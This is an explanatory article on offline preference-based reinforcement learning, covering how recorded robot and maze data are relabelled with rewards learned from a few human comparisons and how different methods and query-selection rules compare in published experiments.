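# Reusing Offline Data to Meet a New Human Preference, and the Limits of Doing So

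## What does it mean to reuse old data for a new preference?

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning is a way to teach a machine a new task without new practice. It starts from a fixed record of past behaviour, usually gathered for another purpose, and adds a person's judgments about clips from that record. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) used recordings of a simulated ball rolling between random points of an open maze. The user wanted the ball to circle the maze counter-clockwise repeatedly, although none of the recordings contains a complete lap.

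The recordings stay as they are. They list where the ball was, how fast it was moving, what push acted on it, and where it was a moment later. The user adds new information by watching two short clips from the recordings and picking the one that looks more like circling. Nobody may roll the ball again, in the real maze or a faithful simulator, until training is over. Under these rules, Shin and colleagues obtained a controller that makes the ball circle.

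The ban on new trials is only a convention of the experiment for a ball in a simulated maze, but it is a real constraint in other settings. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a system that chooses medical treatments. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained system treat a patient, and using a partly trained one is out of the question, but hospitals already hold treatment histories to learn from. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, add online teaching and recommendation, where the students and users are part of the environment and are hard to simulate accurately.

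### States, policies and returns

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For the ball, it is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. An *action* is what the controller does in that state, here a push along each axis. A state, an action and the next state make up one *transition*. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of transitions, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory. The *offline dataset* is the whole fixed collection of recorded data.

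A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the possible actions, in each state. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the recordings. The maze data come from a collection of test problems called *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). Their behaviour policy was a planner that repeatedly picked a goal at random and steered the ball there through a series of waypoints.

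A *reward* is a number r(s, a) attached to a state and an action, high where the step serves the user. The *return* is the total over a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 instead of infinity. A finite total matters for a task such as circling, which has no end. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return.

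### Why recordings can outlive their purpose

Levine and colleagues write the probability that a policy produces a given trajectory τ as a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here d₀ is the chance of starting in a particular state, and T, the *dynamics*, is the chance that an action in one state leads to the next. The reward does not appear in the formula. At a given position and speed, a push to the left moves the ball the same way whether the user wants it to go to a corner or do a lap. The recorded transitions therefore stay accurate under a new preference, and only the scores need replacing. This is called *relabelling*, and it can be done many times with one dataset. The experiments in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, relabel the same data for every task in a set.

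Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It could perhaps learn to make onion-and-carrot soup using only recordings of those two soups being made.

The argument holds only if the dynamics stay the same. Shin and colleagues build this condition into their problem by using data from other tasks in the *same* environment. If someone moves a wall after the data are recorded, the old transitions through that spot become wrong, and no one can detect the change from the old data alone. The assumption is less safe for data about students, customers or patients, because people change.

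It also needs a state that contains the information that matters. A patient's file may omit something the doctor saw at the bedside and acted on. Two patients with identical entries can then respond differently to the same drug, and an analysis of the files may attribute to the drug an effect that is due to the doctor's unrecorded reason for choosing it. Levine and colleagues therefore suggest treating medical cases as *partially observed*, meaning that the observations reveal only part of the underlying state. Missing information can also make it impossible to apply the new preference. For example, relabelling cannot favour a quieter robot if nobody recorded sound.

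### From comparisons to rewards

Most people would struggle to put a number on each step of a rolling ball. Choosing between two clips is easier. The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. If two segments have summed rewards R₁ and R₂, the probability that the person prefers segment 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

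If two segments have returns of 2 and 1, ignoring discounting, the probability of choosing the first is e² / (e² + e), which is about 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. Returns of 4 and 2 give 0.88, so a larger gap makes the choice more predictable.

Training uses the formula to infer unknown rewards from known choices. An algorithm adjusts a *reward model*, a learned function that scores states and actions, until the person's actual choices come out as probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the segment with return 2 and 1.31 if they picked the other one. The larger penalty leads to a larger change in the scores, in favour of the segment the person picked.

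*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended this method to deep neural networks, using clips of one to two seconds. The paper likens the scores to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. It also assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which would lower the 0.73 above to about 0.71. This assumption limits how much one careless answer can distort the scores. The system kept running new trials while people judged them, so it was not offline.

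Summed reward is a convenient assumption about how people choose, but perhaps not the best one. Suppose reward comes only at a goal and neither of two clips reaches it, but the ball moves toward the goal in one and away from it in the other. Both sums are zero, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, though most people would pick the one where the ball is getting closer. In the tests reported in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), human choices were fitted better by a model based on regret, roughly how far a segment falls short of the best available behaviour, than by summed reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) still describes summed reward as the most common model, and attributes its appeal to its simplicity and the amount of research that rests on it.

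The person may need to answer only a few questions. In the experiments in *OPRIDE* (2026), about ten comparisons were usually enough for reasonable performance. The paper's analysis splits the final policy's shortfall into a part due to limited recordings and a part due to limited comparisons. This fits their different roles here, since the recordings provide the information about how the world works and the comparisons only have to supply the goal.

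### Learning without trying

With the transitions scored, what remains is *offline reinforcement learning*: finding a policy that earns high reward from the dataset alone. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The estimate satisfies a recursive equation,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

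where s′ is the next state. The trouble sits in the maximum. It runs over every action possible in s′, including actions that no recording contains, and for those the network can only extrapolate. Some of the guesses come out too high and some too low. The maximum picks out the high ones, and the next round of updates passes them back to earlier states.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed that learning from old data can fail badly. They trained two copies of a standard algorithm on identical data from a simulated hopping robot, but only one copy controlled the robot. The other copy did markedly worse in every trial. When they trained the algorithm on a million transitions from an expert controller, it soon drifted to actions the expert would not take, and its value estimates grew without limit. An online learner would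 have tried those overrated actions, received a poor reward and revised its estimates, but an offline learner cannot try them. The algorithm is old now, but Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, still lists overestimated extrapolation among the field's main difficulties.

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy was to keep the policy close to actions that resemble the data. A related idea, *pessimism*, is to score a policy by a low estimate of its value wherever the data leave that value uncertain. Jiang and Xie explain it with a one-step choice between options, illustrated here with invented numbers. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Option A has 1,000 recorded uses with an average reward of 0.70, and option B has two uses with an average of 0.90. A rule that picks the higher average would choose B based on only two trials, which may have been lucky. A standard 95 per cent margin of error, √(ln(2/0.05)/2n) for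 n uses, is about 0.04 for A and 0.96 for B. Subtracting it gives low estimates of 0.66 for A and just below zero for B, so a pessimistic rule picks A.

B may really be better. Jiang and Xie prove that, as long as the margins hold, the loss from the pessimistic choice is no larger than the gap between the best option's true value and its low estimate. This guarantee is strong only when the data contain plenty of the best behaviour, a property called *coverage*. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner inherits its coverage from the behaviour policy and cannot improve it.

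### Imitation and stitching

A simpler way to use recordings is *imitation*, which trains a policy to take the recorded action in each state. Imitation needs no rewards, so it cannot respond to a new preference. A policy that imitates the maze recordings will keep rolling the ball between random points. One could imitate only the trajectories that the user likes, but the maze recordings contain no complete lap to select.

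Plain imitation is also fragile over long tasks, even when every recorded action is correct. Levine and colleagues cite a bound for a policy that runs for H steps and errs with probability ε in familiar states. Each mistake can take the policy into unfamiliar states where it makes more, so the expected number of mistakes can grow with H²ε. If an expert could label the states that the policy actually reaches, the figure would be Hε. With 100 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, the two figures are 100 and 1.

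*Stitching* makes the lap possible by joining pieces of different recorded trajectories into behaviour that no single trajectory contains. In the basic case given by Fu and colleagues, one recording goes from A to B, another goes from B to C, and the learner puts together a route from A to C. The value equation does this without any special machinery, because the calculation doesn't depend on which recording a step came from. Suppose the first recording continued from B into a dead end, and the new reward is 1 for the step from B to C and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, stepping from B to C has value 1, so stepping from A to B has value 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A policy that follows the higher values goes from A through B to C.

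B must be the same *state*, or nearly the same, in both recordings. A ball that crosses the same point at high speed in the opposite direction is in a different state, so the join may fail. *DaCe-DT* (2026) warns of "false stitching points" when a single model learns many tasks from unevenly covered data.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, a 2025 study of job scheduling, tests a policy learned offline from data produced by a random behaviour policy. The random policy's best schedules had an average gap of 28.16 per cent, where a smaller gap means a better schedule. The learned policy reduced the gap to 10.68 per cent in a single attempt. This result is consistent with stitching but does not show that stitching caused the improvement. The study also notes that when the data lack a useful action around some decision, a conservative learner has no evidence for giving that action a high value.

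The distinction between imitation and offline reinforcement learning has become slightly less clear. The Decision Transformer, a sequence model that imitates recordings while conditioning on a desired return, is weaker at stitching because it trains on sequences that actually occurred, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) does the stitching before training. It finds and checks connections between recorded robot segments, then adds them to the dataset as new examples that an ordinary imitation policy can use.

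### Transitions, old labels and trained models

"Reusing old data" can mean reusing transitions, old preference labels, or an already trained policy or model, and some of these transfer to a new preference better than others.

Transitions carry over best, for the reasons above, and can be useful even with crude rewards. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a robot learning to cut an onion, with a little data on that task and more on others, such as picking up an onion or cutting a carrot. Giving the other tasks' data the lowest possible reward can be enough to make that data usable.

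Old preference labels depend on the goal people had in mind when they compared the clips. Someone who compared maze clips for "reach the far corner quickly" may have rejected segments that would be useful for running a lap. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use this dependence in *Robometer* to train a reward model for robots. They pair recordings of two different tasks, pick one of the two instructions at random, and mark the recording that matches it as preferred. Picking the other instruction would reverse the label. An old label helps with a new preference only as far as the old and new preferences agree, for instance if both users dislike collisions.

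Whether a trained model can be reused for a new preference depends on what it learned. A model that predicts the next state learns only dynamics, so it can be reused as transitions can, though its errors carry over. A policy chooses actions to meet the old goal, and a reward model normally scores behaviour against that goal too, unless it takes the goal as an input. Robometer is a reward model that takes a written instruction, and it learned from over a million trajectories across 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. Liang and colleagues used it for offline learning and several other purposes, with success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative in their policy-learning experiments. A model like this may remove the need for new comparisons when the user can write the preference as an instruction, but a user who can recognise a graceful lap and not describe one will still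 have to judge clips.

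## How can a preference be learned from old recordings and turned into behaviour?

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) presented a first version of the method in a workshop paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*. The 2023 paper calls it Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning, or OPRL. It combines existing techniques. Earlier methods also learned rewards from comparisons, but they usually had to run a robot or a simulator to produce the clips. OPRL takes the clips from the recordings, so neither the questions nor the training require a new trial.

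### The procedure

1. Cut the recorded trajectories into short segments and pair them at random.
2. Show the user a few pairs and note which segment they prefer in each.
3. Train several reward models on the answers. Shin and colleagues use seven neural networks that differ only in their random starting values. They tend to agree where the answers settle the matter and to differ elsewhere.
4. Pick another pair, usually one on which the models disagree, and ask the user about it. Add the answer, train again, and repeat until the budget of questions runs out.
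5. Give every transition in the full dataset a score from the learned reward.
6. Run an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the rescored dataset.

In the mazes, the user judges five pairs at the start and one more per round. For a simulated running robot, whose state has 17 numbers instead of four, the user judges 50 pairs at the start and ten more per round.

Training the reward model means minimising the Bradley–Terry penalty, summed over all the answers:

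$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(\sigma^+,\,\sigma^-)} \log \frac{e^{\sum_{s \in \sigma^+} \hat r_\theta(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s \in \sigma^+} \hat r_\theta(s)} + e^{\sum_{s \in \sigma^-} \hat r_\theta(s)}}$$

Here σ⁺ is the segment the user chose, σ⁻ is the one they rejected, and r̂ is the reward model with adjustable parameters θ. This version scores the state but not the action.

That is enough to learn a preference for circling, because the state includes velocity. A ball going counter-clockwise moves up on the right side of the maze, left along the top, down on the left side and right along the bottom. The network can learn to give those combinations of position and velocity high scores without representing a whole lap. It could not learn a preference such as "visit the left corner once, then stay away", because that depends on where the ball has already been.

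The reward model can also score a large dataset after learning from only a few answers. In one small maze, 15 comparisons were enough for it to score a million transitions usefully.

For the last step, Shin and colleagues mostly use *advantage-weighted regression*. This algorithm imitates the recorded actions but gives each one a weight:

$$w(s,a) = \exp\left(\frac{R(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

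R is the return that followed the action, under the new scores. V is the average return from that state, and β controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose the recordings contain equal numbers of left and right turns at a junction, with returns of 3 for left and 1 for right. The average is 2, so with β = 1 the weights are e¹ and e⁻¹, or 2.72 and 0.37. The policy then learns about seven times as strongly from the left turns as from the right turns. If the user prefers the opposite behaviour, the returns and weights change. The policy chooses an action separately in each state, so its path can start along one recording and continue along another.

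### Tests on behaviour that the recordings lack

Shin and colleagues used the open-maze recordings to teach the counter-clockwise orbit, a clockwise orbit, the shapes of a digital 2 and a Z, and staying near the top. One of the authors judged the clips for the counter-clockwise orbit. As evidence of success, they plot paths that resemble the intended shapes, but they don't report how often the policy succeeds.

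In another test, closer to a practical request, the user wanted the ball to reach a goal in a maze with walls without entering a region in the middle. A reward only for reaching the goal would not have expressed this preference. After 25 comparisons, the learned policy took a longer route around the region. The evidence is again a plot of sample paths.

CartPole is a standard test problem in which a controller pushes a cart with a pole hinged on top left or right along a track. Normally an attempt ends when the pole falls, but Shin and colleagues let every attempt run for 200 steps, so the pole could swing below the track and the cart could leave the visible area. They recorded 1,000 trajectories of random pushes and trained a separate policy for each of three preferences.

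| Preferred behaviour | Average steps out of 200 in the random data | Average steps out of 200 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

The two results for spinning differ more than they appear to. The measure counts the steps on which the cart is in view and the pole is moving in the right direction. A pole that only swings back and forth moves in the right direction about half the time, so it would score about 100 if the cart stayed in view. A score of 190 therefore requires almost continuous rotation, but 128 is only a modest improvement on swinging. The two tasks are mirror images, so the gap is probably due to chance in the data, the comparisons or the training.

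Random data were also unusually helpful here. Random pushes already balanced the pole for 23 steps per trajectory and often spun it in both directions. The open-maze recordings cover a small space with trips between random points. A robot arm moving at random would hardly ever pick up a cup, so these successes are weak evidence about tasks in which a crucial step is rare.

For tasks with a known reward, Shin and colleagues had a computer answer the questions by choosing the segment with the higher true return. Fifteen such comparisons were enough to bring the policy close to one trained on the true reward in the smallest maze, but not in the larger one. They suspect that segments are a poor way to convey a goal when the destination matters more than the path. They averaged each benchmark result over three random seeds, too few for small differences to mean much.

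### Six people teach the same goal

Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study with six participants. Each person answered 100 questions about random pairs of clips to teach the ball a goal position in the larger maze. The researchers collected these answers in advance because the reward models could not retrain quickly enough between questions. The algorithm then picked 15 of the answers to learn from.

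When the algorithm could choose from all 600 answers, its policy scored 122.6, which is 91 per cent of the 134.6 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. When it could use only one person's answers, the average was 117.25, or 87 per cent, and individual results ranged from about 114 to 122. A policy trained on a constant reward, which carries no information about the goal, had scored about 31 in this maze.

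The single-person average is the better guide to how well the method can serve one user. Pooling the answers made sense because the researchers had given all six participants the same goal, whereas answers teaching six different goals would have conflicted. Judging by plots of the learned paths, all six also taught the counter-clockwise orbit. Human answers were evidently consistent enough for the method to work in these mazes, but no participant had to work out and convey a preference of their own.

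### Going from comparisons to a policy directly

A separate reward model is another source of error. Errors in its scores carry over to the value estimates, and from there to the policy. Several methods from 2023 therefore don't use a separate reward model.

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, object that one number per step is too narrow a channel for some preferences. Their alternative is Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization, or OPPO, which describes a whole trajectory by a list of numbers, z. One network, the encoder, compresses each trajectory into its z. A second network, the policy, learns to reproduce the trajectory's actions from the states and z. Training then searches for an ideal list z\* that is near those of preferred trajectories and far from those of rejected ones. The penalty for each comparison is

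$$\max\big(d(z^*, z^+) - d(z^*, z^-) + m,\; 0\big)$$

where d is distance and m is a chosen margin. With m = 1, distances of 2 to the preferred trajectory and 4 to the rejected one give no penalty. Distances of 3 and 2.5 give a penalty of 1.5, which pulls z\* towards the preferred trajectory. After training, the policy runs with z\* as its input.

Kang and colleagues tested OPPO on nine D4RL datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running, with computer-generated answers. On the benchmark's scale, 100 is roughly an expert's score. The nine scores totalled 718 with z\* and 582 with the z of the best recorded trajectory, so the search did more than pick out a good recording. A similar sequence model with a learned reward totalled 683. With human answers on four of the datasets, OPPO totalled 382, against 335 for a method with a more elaborate reward model.

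Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, keep the value function and drop the reward model. They rearrange the value equation to recover the reward that a given set of values implies:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

If an action has value 5, the next state also has value 5, and γ is 0.9, the implied reward, Q − γV, is 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. Training can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust Q until the formula gives the user's answers a high probability. Recordings that nobody has compared still help, because they improve the estimates of V.

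This approach needs a way to keep the implied rewards from growing too large. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length, but at γ = 0.9 it raises every value by 10. The values can therefore keep growing without making the answers any less probable. Hejna and Sadigh penalise large implied rewards. Without this penalty, the score on one hopping dataset fell from 74 to 10.

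With human answers, their method performed about as well as their own reward-model baseline on most of eight datasets, and its results varied less between runs. But on another hopping dataset, the method scored 75 and the baseline scored 103. The authors acknowledge that training can be unstable because the implied reward and the policy change at the same time.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, also remove the value function. They assume that people choose the segment with less regret, the model that *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* found to fit human choices better than summed reward. Regret depends on the *advantage* of each action, which is its value minus the value of acting as well as possible from that state. In a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness, the best policy π\* satisfies

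$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

where α sets how much randomness is worth. The unknown advantages in the preference formula can therefore give way to the policy's own action probabilities:

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{e^{\sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}}{e^{\sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)} + e^{\sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}}$$

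With α = 1 and no discounting, each exponential is the product of the action probabilities in that segment. If the policy gives the two actions in the chosen segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the product is 0.30. If the rejected segment's actions have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.10. The predicted chance of the user's choice is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. Training raises this chance by making the chosen actions more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

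This is simple, but the formula does not include the next state, so the method does not use the recordings to work out where an action leads. The user has to supply that information by recognising that a clip is heading the right way even when it stops far from the goal. In OPRL, by contrast, the value calculation can derive an action's consequences from the recordings.

The difference should show up in the number of answers required, and the experiments are consistent with this. Hejna and colleagues used simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. A separately trained expert model supplied the preferences. In one setting it compared every pair among 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million comparisons. In another it made 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments. In this second setting, the new method beat a reward model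 with offline reinforcement learning on five of six tasks when given the state as numbers, and did about equally well when given images. It trained about 1.6 times as fast on images.

They also tried using 100 or 500 human comparisons per dataset. Because these were so few, they first trained a model to predict the person's choice between whole segments and used its predictions as additional answers. The method then beat the reward-model baseline on three of four datasets. On the fourth, it scored 48 against the baseline's 72, perhaps because the person chose by rules planned in advance, which the regret model may not fit.

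Many policies also fit a limited set of comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody recorded. To break these ties, Hejna and colleagues give the rejected segment less weight in the formula, which lowers the penalty for policies that stay close to the recorded actions. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a variant that uses the ratio between the policy's probabilities and those of a reference policy.

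### Other ways to turn choices into rewards

*Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) assigns rewards without fitting a model. Every step of a chosen clip gets +1 and every step of a rejected clip gets −1. A bigger gap between the two clips' totals always makes the user's choice more probable, so if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the best-fitting rewards are −1 and 1. This holds exactly when no state-action pair occurs twice in the data.

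Fitting the user's answers does not always recover what the user wanted. For example, a clip may lose because of one bad movement at the end, but even its good steps get −1. The learning algorithm has to average out such mistakes over many clips.

Xu and colleagues tested the labels on nine simulated locomotion datasets with computer-generated preferences. The scores added up to 587, compared with 506 for a fitted reward model and 765 for the true rewards. Hejna and Sadigh's method reached only 351, although it also had access to the full set of unlabelled recordings. It did much better in its original paper, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the setup. The comparison with the reward model is also limited, because both policies trained only on clips that had appeared in preference comparisons. The reward model was therefore not used to score the rest of the recordings, which is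 its main advantage when answers are scarce.

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward model and try to limit the damage from its errors. They give an example of stitching going wrong. Two recordings begin at A, one going through B to D and the other through C to E. A third begins elsewhere and goes through C to D. The best route from A is the recorded one through B. But if the reward model scores the step from C to D as 3 when it is really worth 2, a learner that maximises total reward may join A–C to C–D, a route that is in no recording and is worse than the one through B. Maximising the total makes the learner especially likely to choose steps that the reward model has overrated.

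Their remedy combines a Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded trajectories with high returns, with a value function that can favour stitched routes. The value function has little influence at first and gains more as training proceeds. They also put each reward model's scores on a common scale before averaging them, because the raw scores barely differ from one step to the next.

With answers from crowdsourced workers, the method averaged 82.9 on nine locomotion datasets. The strongest alternative the authors ran themselves, a transformer that also uses value estimates, averaged 78.3. The method's average fell to 79.6 without the gradual change in influence and to 80.3 without the common scale. The paper also lists 71.7 for OPRL, a figure taken from another team's experiments.

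This caution could be a drawback for a really new preference. The recordings in these tests already showed robots moving forward, which was the goal. For the orbit, the best recorded trajectory covers only part of a lap, and a policy that stays close to such trajectories may never complete a lap.

### When the preference changes again

All these methods can reuse the recordings but need new answers for a new preference. They differ in how much else they can reuse and how broadly the new answers apply.

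| Method | What can stay | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| OPRL | All recorded transitions | The reward model, the scores and the policy |
| OPPO | Possibly the encoder and the policy | The ideal list z\* |
| Inverse preference learning | All recorded transitions | The value function and the policy |
| Contrastive preference learning | A policy that imitates the data, as a starting point | The policy, using many new comparisons |
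| Binary labels | The compared clips, without their old labels | The labels and the policy |
| Return regularisation | All recorded transitions | The reward models, the scores, the value function and the policy |

OPPO looks the easiest to redirect, because its policy can already reproduce different behaviours for different values of z. In normal training, however, the comparisons also train the encoder to place trajectories further apart when the user would judge them differently. When Kang and colleagues prevented this, the total score on three datasets fell from 200 to 184. The drop is modest, but the encoder in that test had not learned from any preference. An encoder trained on an old preference might do worse, because it could place trajectories close together that the new user would judge differently.

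Binary labels need no fitting, but they cover only the clips that the user has compared. Ten comparisons of 20-step clips label 400 transitions, which leaves almost all of a million-transition dataset without a score. A reward model can score the whole dataset after the same ten answers, though it may score much of it badly. This makes OPRL's extra stage more attractive when each user can answer only a few questions.

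More direct evidence also supports OPRL on this point. Shin and colleagues taught several behaviours from one maze dataset and three from one CartPole dataset, with new training each time. In the experiments described above, the direct methods learned a single goal from each dataset. Tu and colleagues argue that such methods struggle to go beyond the behaviour in the data. Hejna and colleagues' method did consistently beat a policy that imitates the best recordings, but the recordings they used already included many successes at the task.

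### Harder tasks with ten answers

*OPRIDE* (2026) keeps OPRL's two stages and improves both the choice of questions and the use of the learned reward. The change to the second stage is a form of pessimism. Several value functions, each based on a different reward model, estimate the value of every recorded action. Where their estimates differ most, the algorithm lowers the discount factor so that uncertain future rewards count for less. For example, a next state with an estimated value of 10 contributes 9.9 at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 7.5 at 0.75.

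With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten Meta-World tasks and OPRL averaged 30.4. On the task of inserting a peg from the side, OPRIDE scored 79.0 and OPRL scored 3.5. Noisy versions of a scripted controller produced only 5 per cent of the data, so competent behaviour was probably present but rare. In mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and OPRL averaged 27.1. The largest maze had two datasets, and OPRIDE scored only 27.5 on one and 21.5 on the other. OPRL did much worse here than with the rolling ball, which suggests that its early success depended a good deal on the tasks being easy.

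These tasks are still simulated. The human recordings that Kang and colleagues used come from people operating a simulated arm, so we can't judge from them how well the methods would work on a physical robot with worn joints or faulty sensors. Robometer takes the preference as a written instruction, so we can't tell from its results whether a few comparisons from a new user could redirect a physical robot using only data from other tasks.

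## Which comparisons should the user make, and how can the answers mislead?

If a user will answer only ten questions, most of them need to be informative. Random pairs of clips from a large dataset often aren't, either because the reward models can already predict the answer or because neither clip has much to do with what the user wants. OPRL therefore has the algorithm choose the pairs, and several later methods are meant to improve on its rule.

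### Asking where the reward models disagree

Each of OPRL's reward models predicts a winner for every candidate pair. If a fraction p of the models pick the first clip, the *disagreement* is

$$p(1-p)$$

With five models, a 3-to-2 split gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, a 4-to-1 split gives 0.16, and a unanimous vote gives 0. The algorithm scores many random pairs this way and shows the user the one with the highest disagreement. The search is fast because the clips already exist and a graphics processor can score many of them at once.

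Counting votes ignores how confident each model is. *Information gain* takes confidence into account:

$$I = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y \mid \theta)\big]$$

Y is the user's answer and θ is one of the reward models. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the uncertainty of the models' averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual models. Suppose three models give the first clip a 95 per cent chance of winning and two give it 5 per cent. The averaged prediction is 59 per cent, with an entropy of 0.98 bits, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits. The information gain is the difference, about 0.69 bits. If the predictions are 51 and 49 per cent instead, the disagreement is still 0.24 but the information gain is almost zero, because all five predictions are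 close to 50 per cent and neither answer would be strong evidence against any model.

On five tasks, Shin and colleagues compared these rules with choosing pairs at random. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Larger maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
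| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

The paper's discussion states that choosing pairs by disagreement beat choosing them at random on all five tasks, but its table shows this on only four. Random pairs won on merging traffic by 110.1 to 89.0, and an earlier passage also names them as the best choice there. The kitchen scores need particular caution because the policy trained on the true reward scored only 0.3 on that task's own scale, so tiny differences look large after rescaling.

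Shin and colleagues also tried replacing the several models with one network, which takes less compute, and switching off random parts of it for each prediction. Choosing pairs by the disagreement among these predictions did worse than choosing them at random on four of the five tasks.

Later tests have been less favourable to choosing comparisons by disagreement. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) gave OPRL 500 comparisons on each of eight simulated robot-arm tasks. OPRL's success rate averaged about 42.5 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent for an ordinary reward model trained on random pairs.

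### Asking about behaviour that might be best

One reason for the weak results is that choosing comparisons by disagreement ignores which parts of the reward function matter for finding the best policy. *OPRIDE* illustrates the problem with four actions. Two of them end the task immediately, with an uncertain reward between −1 and 1. The other two have a known immediate reward of 0 but lead to states with high returns. Reward models disagree most about the first two actions, so the algorithm asks the user to compare them. The best policy takes neither of these actions, so the answer doesn't help find it.

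OPRIDE therefore compares values, which include later rewards. After each answer, it trains two reward models and then a value function for each. It picks the two recorded clips that maximise

$$\big|\big(V_1(\tau_1) - V_2(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_1(\tau_2) - V_2(\tau_2)\big)\big|$$

Suppose V₁ gives the clips values of 8 and 3, and V₂ gives them 4 and 7. The result is (8 − 4) − (3 − 7) = 8. V₁ puts the first clip ahead by 5 and V₂ puts the second ahead by 3, so the user's answer will be strong evidence against one of them. If V₂ had given values of 6 and 1, the result would be 0. The two functions would still give each clip different values, but the gap between the clips would be the same, and a comparison only provides information about that gap.

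Unlike the version in the paper's theoretical analysis, this formula does not check whether either clip belongs to a policy that could be the best. The theoretical version first lists the policies that could still be optimal, then looks for a pair of them on which the reward functions differ.

With ten comparisons, OPRIDE roughly doubled OPRL's averages, reaching 65.3 on Meta-World and 56.8 in the four-legged robot's mazes. (The ten Meta-World scores in the paper's table average 67.3.) Information Directed Reward Learning, a 2021 method that also chooses comparisons whose answers help identify the best policy, came closer to OPRIDE, averaging 57.0 on Meta-World and 52.8 in the mazes. Most of the improvement over OPRL may therefore come from choosing comparisons this way, and less from OPRIDE's particular formula.

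Another test, on seven Meta-World tasks, separates the effect of how OPRIDE chooses questions from the effect of its other change, which lowers the discount factor where value estimates are uncertain. These averages come from the individual task scores.

| Questions | Discount factor | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed | 45.8 |
| Random | Lower where uncertain | 58.1 |
| Reward disagreement | Lower where uncertain | 56.8 |
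| Value differences | Lower where uncertain | 83.5 |

Selecting pairs by disagreement did no better here than selecting them at random. The advantage of selecting by value differences varied widely between tasks. On inserting a peg, value differences scored 79.0 and disagreement scored 9.7, but on reaching for a target the scores were 88.0 and 86.6.

Ten comparisons can also be too few. On a hammering task, OPRIDE scored 50.3 with ten comparisons, 75.9 with 20 and 79.1 with 30, and another 70 added less than one point. On a disassembly task, its score rose only from 26.6 with ten comparisons to 38.3 with 100, so something other than a lack of comparisons must be limiting it.

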